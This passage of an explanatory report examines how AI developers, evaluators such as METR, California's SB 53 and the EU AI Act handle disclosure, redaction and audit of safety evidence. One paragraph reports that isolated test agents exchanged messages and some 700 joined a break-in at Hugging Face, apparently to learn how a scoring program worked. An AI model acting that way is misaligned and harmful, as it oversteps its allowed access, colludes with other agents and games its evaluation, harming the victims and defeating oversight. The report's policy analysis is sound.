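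This argument is more plausible for some redactions than for others. Like DeepSeek's training method, a method for automating research would mainly help well-equipped developers, and withholding it could slow them down. They would learn less about how to automate research from an estimate of how much each kind of work had accelerated, and the estimate would help outsiders judge the danger. Competitors can already learn from METR's published conclusion that automated research is producing gains. As with GPT-4, the public can't tell whether Anthropic made a particular redaction for safety or commercial reasons.

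thezvi would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as the price of getting the study at all. He also supported a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. That would give the evidence to readers whom the company had not chosen, though members of Congress would need expert help to interpret it.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI said in a 2025 survey that it has the final say over the text that outside evaluators contribute to its system cards. A company with that control can soften criticism without a visible redaction. OpenAI was more open about gpt-oss, publishing the urgent recommendations it had rejected and its reasons for rejecting them.

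METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident appeared separately from any system card. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cyberattacks broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked. These findings show how serious the failure was without explaining how to repeat the break-in. Readers have to rely on METR for the counts because the public can't inspect the records behind them. METR's *Featured Research* classes the investigation as a partnership, as it does the reviews of Anthropic's reports.

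Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic took part in METR's pilot study of the risk that AI agents used inside the companies might operate outside their developers' control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. A short statement like this helps readers know whether the missing information matters. Including four companies in one study also lets an evaluator ask each of them about the same danger, which is difficult when every developer designs its own report.

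### Grading access to evidence

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent checks on AI developers, would make such arrangements easier to compare by defining four levels of assurance. The lowest comes from a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest requires continuous checks that would work even if the developer tried to deceive the auditor. Knowing an audit's level would give readers some idea of how much to trust its conclusions.

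Reviews currently involve very different amounts of access. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal risk report, while METR's October team saw company data and questioned staff. A reviewer who sees only the report can find errors in its reasoning but can't tell whether the company left out an inconvenient test result.

Developers can also give readers different levels of access to their risk models, the step-by-step accounts of how an AI model might contribute to a disaster. A published outline lets outsiders see whether the developer has missed a danger, but publishing the detailed steps could help someone carry them out. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying specific routes to new chemical and biological weapons and share them with policymakers, along with recommendations for detecting and responding to such threats. Policymakers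 would then see details that the public does not need.

### Whether invited reviewers are independent

A company that invites its own reviewers can choose sympathetic ones, and a reviewer that hopes to be invited back has reason to soften its criticism. Anthropic's rules address part of this problem. A reviewing organisation must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and nobody who conducts or supervises the review may have a financial interest in the company or a close personal relationship with anyone there. The Trust must approve the choice of reviewer. Anthropic also rules out groups whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on working with AI companies, but very few groups fit that description.

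METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, but companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI give it free access to models and tokens. It could not do much of the work it is known for without that access, so refusing payment reduces its dependence on the companies but doesn't remove it.

METR has nevertheless publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether Anthropic's models had crossed an important threshold. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, so the finding did not simply confirm its own assumptions. A sceptic could argue that the finding did Anthropic little commercial harm, because the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and investors may welcome news of rapid progress. But investors may be less pleased to read that this progress carries a significant risk of accelerating further, and Anthropic had told the public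 in August that the factor was below two.

The source of the evidence is a more serious problem than the reviewers' motives. Anthropic's staff collected much of the data for the October assessment and did some of the analysis. An honest reviewer can still reach a wrong conclusion if the company selects the evidence. METR acknowledged after the 2025 pilot that its practices would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review. GovAI welcomed the greater transparency of Anthropic's risk reports but noted that they still relied largely on self-reporting. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi thought better of the company because its August report disclosed embarrassing facts it could have withheld, but this view presumed that the company was not silently omitting the worst ones.

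Anthropic has also committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, a step that McCandlish described as separate from METR's October assessment. Embedded evaluators could look for evidence themselves instead of waiting for staff to provide it. They would be more independent if a body other than the developer chose and paid them, and if the developer could redact specific secrets from their findings but not veto publication.

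## California and the European Union: duties to disclose and rights to withhold

Anthropic wrote its own redaction rules and can change them. California and the European Union (EU) require some disclosure by law, and each has its own rules on what a developer may withhold from the public.

### What developers must publish in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

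| Who publishes | What they publish | When |
|---|---|---|
| Every frontier developer | A transparency report with the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use, and a way to contact the developer | By the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model |
| Large frontier developers | In the same report, summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far outside evaluators took part, and other steps they took | At the same time |
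| Large frontier developers | A framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risk | After a material change, within 30 days and with a justification; they must review it every year |

A catastrophic risk is a risk of materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

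The definition excludes risk from information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. This is a test of marginal risk, but a narrower one than OpenAI used for gpt-oss. A developer can't dismiss a danger just because a rival's model already gives out the same information, so developers can't keep citing one another's models to justify similar releases.

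SB 53 lets a developer include the required contents of its transparency report in a system card or model card. The long system cards of 2026 can therefore also meet this legal requirement, and readers are unlikely to find a separate report for California. But the law only requires summaries, so a developer could comply with far less than the 244 pages Anthropic published on Claude Mythos Preview.

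A limited release probably doesn't avoid the duty to publish a report. SB 53 counts a model as deployed once a third party can use it, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own software, which seems to go beyond evaluation. A model that stays inside the company needs no public report.

### What California lets a developer remove

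A developer may redact the documents it publishes under SB 53 where this is necessary to protect:

- its trade secrets
- its cybersecurity
- public safety
- the national security of the United States

The developer may also redact information to comply with federal or state law. For each redaction, it must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the redacted information for five years. This is stricter than Anthropic's voluntary policy, under which the company only aims to give a justification.

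The redaction rules leave some large gaps. They cover documents that a developer publishes to comply with SB 53, so they may not apply to a risk report that Anthropic publishes under its own policy. They would not apply to METR's October assessment, because METR published it. Since the law requires only a summary of test results, a developer can also leave out a score without redacting anything, and would then not have to describe the omission.

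SB 53 also limits such omissions by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This ban extends beyond the required documents, so it could apply to a voluntary report. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

SB 53 does not require developers to disclose the kinds of training details that OpenAI withheld about GPT-4 in 2023, so a developer could still leave them out today without giving a reason.

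The law also does not require a developer to send anyone the unredacted version. California's Attorney General could presumably demand it in a lawsuit, and it should still exist because of the five-year rule.

### What California receives in confidence

Large frontier developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and reports to the office. Companies may use their strongest models for their own research long before anyone outside can, so these summaries could cover dangers that no public document mentions.

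The office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The summaries are also exempt from the California Public Records Act, so a journalist can't obtain them with a records request. They summarize the developer's own assessment, and the law doesn't require the developer to attach the evidence.

Officials may learn more when something goes wrong. A frontier developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. From January 2027 the office must produce an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, with the details anonymised and combined.

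SB 53 also protects employees who assess or manage the risk of such incidents. They can report to the Attorney General if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken this law. Some of them will have read the unredacted documents, so they are the most likely to notice when a redaction hides a serious problem.

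The legislature considered a stronger check. An earlier version of the bill, recorded in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030 to check whether they were following their own safety protocols and to send the Attorney General a high-level summary. The enacted law has no such requirement. The same earlier version required developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail", but they now have to describe how they "approach" ten subjects, which allows much more general descriptions.

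New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 are also relevant to redaction and audit. California's SB 53 does not require that a regulator receive the unredacted version or that an outside auditor see it, so these are the main points to compare.

### The EU's Model Documentation Form

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Under Article 53, a developer must keep technical documentation for regulators, give other documentation to companies that build on the model, and publish a summary of the content used for training. The main regulator is the AI Office, part of the European Commission, but national authorities also have a role.

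Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply, but following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, transparency chapter). Developers who don't follow it must use another adequate way to show the Commission that they comply.

The chapter comes with a form on which each item has a tick for every group of readers that should receive it. The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* divides the more sensitive facts as follows:

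| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | To two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Computing used in training | To two significant figures | To the nearest power of ten | Nothing |
| Length of training | In days | A range, such as one to three months | Nothing |
| Amount of data | To two significant figures | To one significant figure | Nothing |
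| Training methods and the reasons for them | A description | The same description | Nothing |
| Types of data, broad sources and cleaning methods | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the developer obtained and selected the data | A description | The same description | Nothing |
| Hardware and software needed to use the model | Nothing | Nothing | A description |

Suppose Tern, the fictional bug-finding model, has 73 billion parameters and took 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations to train. The AI Office could obtain both figures. A national authority would learn that Tern has between 50 and 100 billion parameters and took about 10²⁵ operations. A company that wanted to build Tern into its own product would get the parameter range but no information about training compute.

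A reader can combine several rounded figures to recover some of what rounding hides. Training a standard language model takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. Tern would have needed about 5.5 × 10¹³ tokens, which a national authority would see on the form as 5 × 10¹³. The authority could use that figure and the range of parameters to work out that training took roughly 1.5 to 3 × 10²⁵ operations, a much better estimate than the nearest power of ten.

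Under the form, companies building on a model should receive their part without asking, while regulators receive theirs only on request. The companies can also request anything else they need to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. The developer should normally answer within 14 days, though it may protect trade secrets. The AI Office must state the legal basis and purpose of its request, and may request only the items strictly necessary for its work at the time.

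*Annex XII* of the European Union's AI Act lists the minimum information that companies building on a model must receive, including "the architecture and number of parameters". But the form gives them only a range for the number of parameters, and whether that satisfies the Act is a matter of interpretation.

### What the public receives in the EU

Developers don't have to publish any of the form. The code only encourages them to consider whether they can release some of it.

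Developers do have to publish the summary of training content, and according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they must use the official template. An explanatory notice from the Commission describes the summary as "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", so that copyright holders and others can exercise their rights. It might list the main datasets and describe the other sources in words, with due regard for trade secrets. The summary should tell readers more than OpenAI's single sentence on the training data for GPT-5.2, but it will do little to help them judge whether a model is dangerous.

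### The full report to the AI Office

The code's safety and security chapter (European Commission, 2025), published in July 2025, applies only to the few models advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Developers who sign the chapter promise to give the AI Office a Model Report by the time they put such a model on the market. They may redact the report only where national security law requires, so they may not withhold trade secrets from the Office.

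If the AI Office considers a developer to be acting in good faith, the developer may submit the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must still submit an interim report with its reasons for releasing the model. Developers must also update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model has not changed.

The report has to contain a great deal of evidence. The version of the chapter on a website that reproduces the European Commission's text lists the contents, which include:

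- why the developer considers the risks acceptable, with its safety margins, and what would make that reasoning fail
- all test results relevant to systemic risk, and how the developer ran and scored the tests
- how the developer got the best performance out of the model
- at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test
- every safeguard, with its limitations

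Of the items in the table of what Tern's developer could publish, this would cover the score, the task description, some transcripts and at least an account of the prompts and tools. Because the samples are chosen at random, a developer can't select only the transcripts that support its conclusion. If five samples aren't enough, the AI Office can ask for more.

The report also includes any reviews by outside evaluators, as far as their confidentiality agreements allow. The AI Office might therefore read a review that a developer had kept from the public. Anthropic, for example, had the right to withhold METR's review of its August report from the public.

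A report this complete would be valuable to a thief because, besides the limits of the safeguards, it may describe new training techniques or designs that make models more capable. Other developers found these kinds of details the most useful in DeepSeek's paper. *Article 78* of the European Union's AI Act requires the Commission and others who apply the Act to protect trade secrets and source code. Oliver and Bommasani add that anyone who receives information from the documentation form must keep it secure against cyberattack.

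The public gets much less. Developers promise to publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary should describe the test results and safeguards at a high level, and developers can remove anything that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information. They don't have to publish a summary if the model is at least about as safe as one they have already assessed. Unlike SB 53, the measure on public summaries doesn't require developers to mark or explain what they have removed.

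### Open-source models

The EU exempts developers of some open-source models from having to provide documentation to regulators and to companies building on the model. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a free and open-source licence that lets people use, change and share it. The developer must also publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use. Exempt developers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content.

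The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The European Commission confirms that developers of these models must notify it and take steps to keep the models safe, even if they are open source. For less advanced models, the exemption leaves documentation on Hugging Face much as it was, with many model cards containing only general warnings.

SB 53 has no exemption for open-source models, but many of them fall below its computing threshold. Training the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million processor-hours on H100s. Even if each processor had run constantly at about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, close to its top speed, the total would have been about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations. That is less than a sixth of California's threshold, so on these figures OpenAI could release gpt-oss today without a transparency report.

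The EU code also exempts a model from its security commitments if a more capable model is already available to download. A thief would gain little from stealing the weaker one. This is again a test of marginal risk, but unlike in SB 53, a rival's release can relax a developer's duties.

### Three facts under two laws

The table below covers three facts about an advanced hosted model from a large developer that has signed the EU code. "Text" marks what the law, the code or the form states, and "Inference" marks a conclusion drawn from its wording.

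| Fact | Regime | Public | Companies building on the model | Regulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result of a biology test | California | Text: a summary of the results of risk assessments. Inference: the score can stay out of it | Inference: only what the public gets | Text: a summary of any risk assessment on internal use. Inference: the score can stay out of this too |
| | EU | Text: a high-level description, where necessary | Inference: nothing automatically, though they can ask if they need it to understand the model | Text: all relevant results, the method and at least five random samples |
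| Computing used in training | California | Inference: only that it exceeds 10²⁶ operations | Inference: only what the public gets | Inference: nothing as a matter of routine |
| | EU | Text: developers need only consider publishing it | Text: the form gives them nothing | Text: two significant figures for the AI Office and the nearest power of ten for national authorities, on request |
| Known weakness in a safeguard | California | Inference: a general mention at most, since the developer can redact for public safety | Inference: only what the public gets | Inference: nothing, unless it appears in a summary on internal use, causes a reportable incident or prompts an employee to come forward |
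| | EU | Text: a high-level description of the safeguards, without anything that would weaken them. Inference: the weakness will probably be missing | Inference: the form has no space for it, but they can ask about limitations | Text: the limitations of every safeguard |

The safeguard weakness is the most troubling of the three. There are good reasons to keep it from the public while the developer repairs it. But a company that has built a product on the model could add its own filter if it knew about the weakness, and neither regime clearly requires the developer to inform that company. In the EU the company has a right to ask about limitations, but this helps only if it already suspects a problem.

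### Published frameworks and first enforcement

SB 53 includes a finding that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" to protect the public. The inconsistency is visible in a November 2025 comparison of company frameworks with the measures in the EU code by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. It listed frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. All five frameworks dated from April to September 2025, before California's governor signed SB 53, so they show what companies were willing to publish voluntarily.

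According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), EU enforcement began on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to demand documents, obtain access to models for testing, order corrective measures and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can sue for, and only against large frontier developers.

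The Commission soon used the first of these powers. On 26 August, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The requests were its first regulatory step under the Act and followed several hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

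Nemko Digital, a certification firm, describes two separate sets of requests, one about security at AI laboratories and the other about copyright, including the public summary of training content. The copyright requests were the ones sent to the more than 30 companies, so on this account that figure isn't a count of the companies that had to answer questions about security.

Article 91 of the EU AI Act, in *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, lets the Commission ask a company for the required documentation and anything else it needs to assess compliance. A request does not mean the Commission has found that the company broke the law. The Act's confidentiality rules cover the answers, so the public may hear about a request without learning what the company disclosed.

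### Whether trade secrets can pass as safety

Critics of both regimes can point to their protection of trade secrets. California lets developers redact information to protect trade secrets as well as public safety, and the EU code lets them remove commercial information from the public summary. An article on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warned that trade secrecy claims make the AI Act harder to enforce, although some of those claims are legitimate. A developer could hide an embarrassing test result by calling it commercially sensitive, and readers would have no way to check.

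The usual defense of withholding information from the public is that regulators and auditors can still see it. Confidentiality may even produce better evidence, since a company is more likely to write down a safeguard's weaknesses for a reader who won't publish them. This defense is fairly strong in the EU, where the AI Office should receive the full Model Report without having to ask and can compare it with the public summary to see what the developer left out.

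The reply is much weaker in California. The state receives only summaries, the developer keeps the full documents, and the legislature dropped the requirement for an auditor. The Attorney General might obtain the withheld text in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to suspect a violation.

A biology test score would tell a rival little about how to build a better model, so a developer that redacts one should have a safety reason. SB 53 helps readers check this by requiring the developer to justify the redaction publicly. But the developer could cite both commercial and safety reasons, as OpenAI did when it withheld details about GPT-4, and readers still wouldn't know which reason applied to the score.

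California requires developers to tell the public when they redact text, but officials don't routinely see what was removed. EU officials do see the full text, though developers don't have to tell the public about redactions. A developer that sells the same model in both places must follow both sets of rules, so the AI Office can check the justifications published in California against the unredacted text. The code doesn't require the office to publish its findings. METR has shown that a reviewer can say whether redactions affect its conclusions without revealing the redacted text, and the AI Office could do the same for public summaries.
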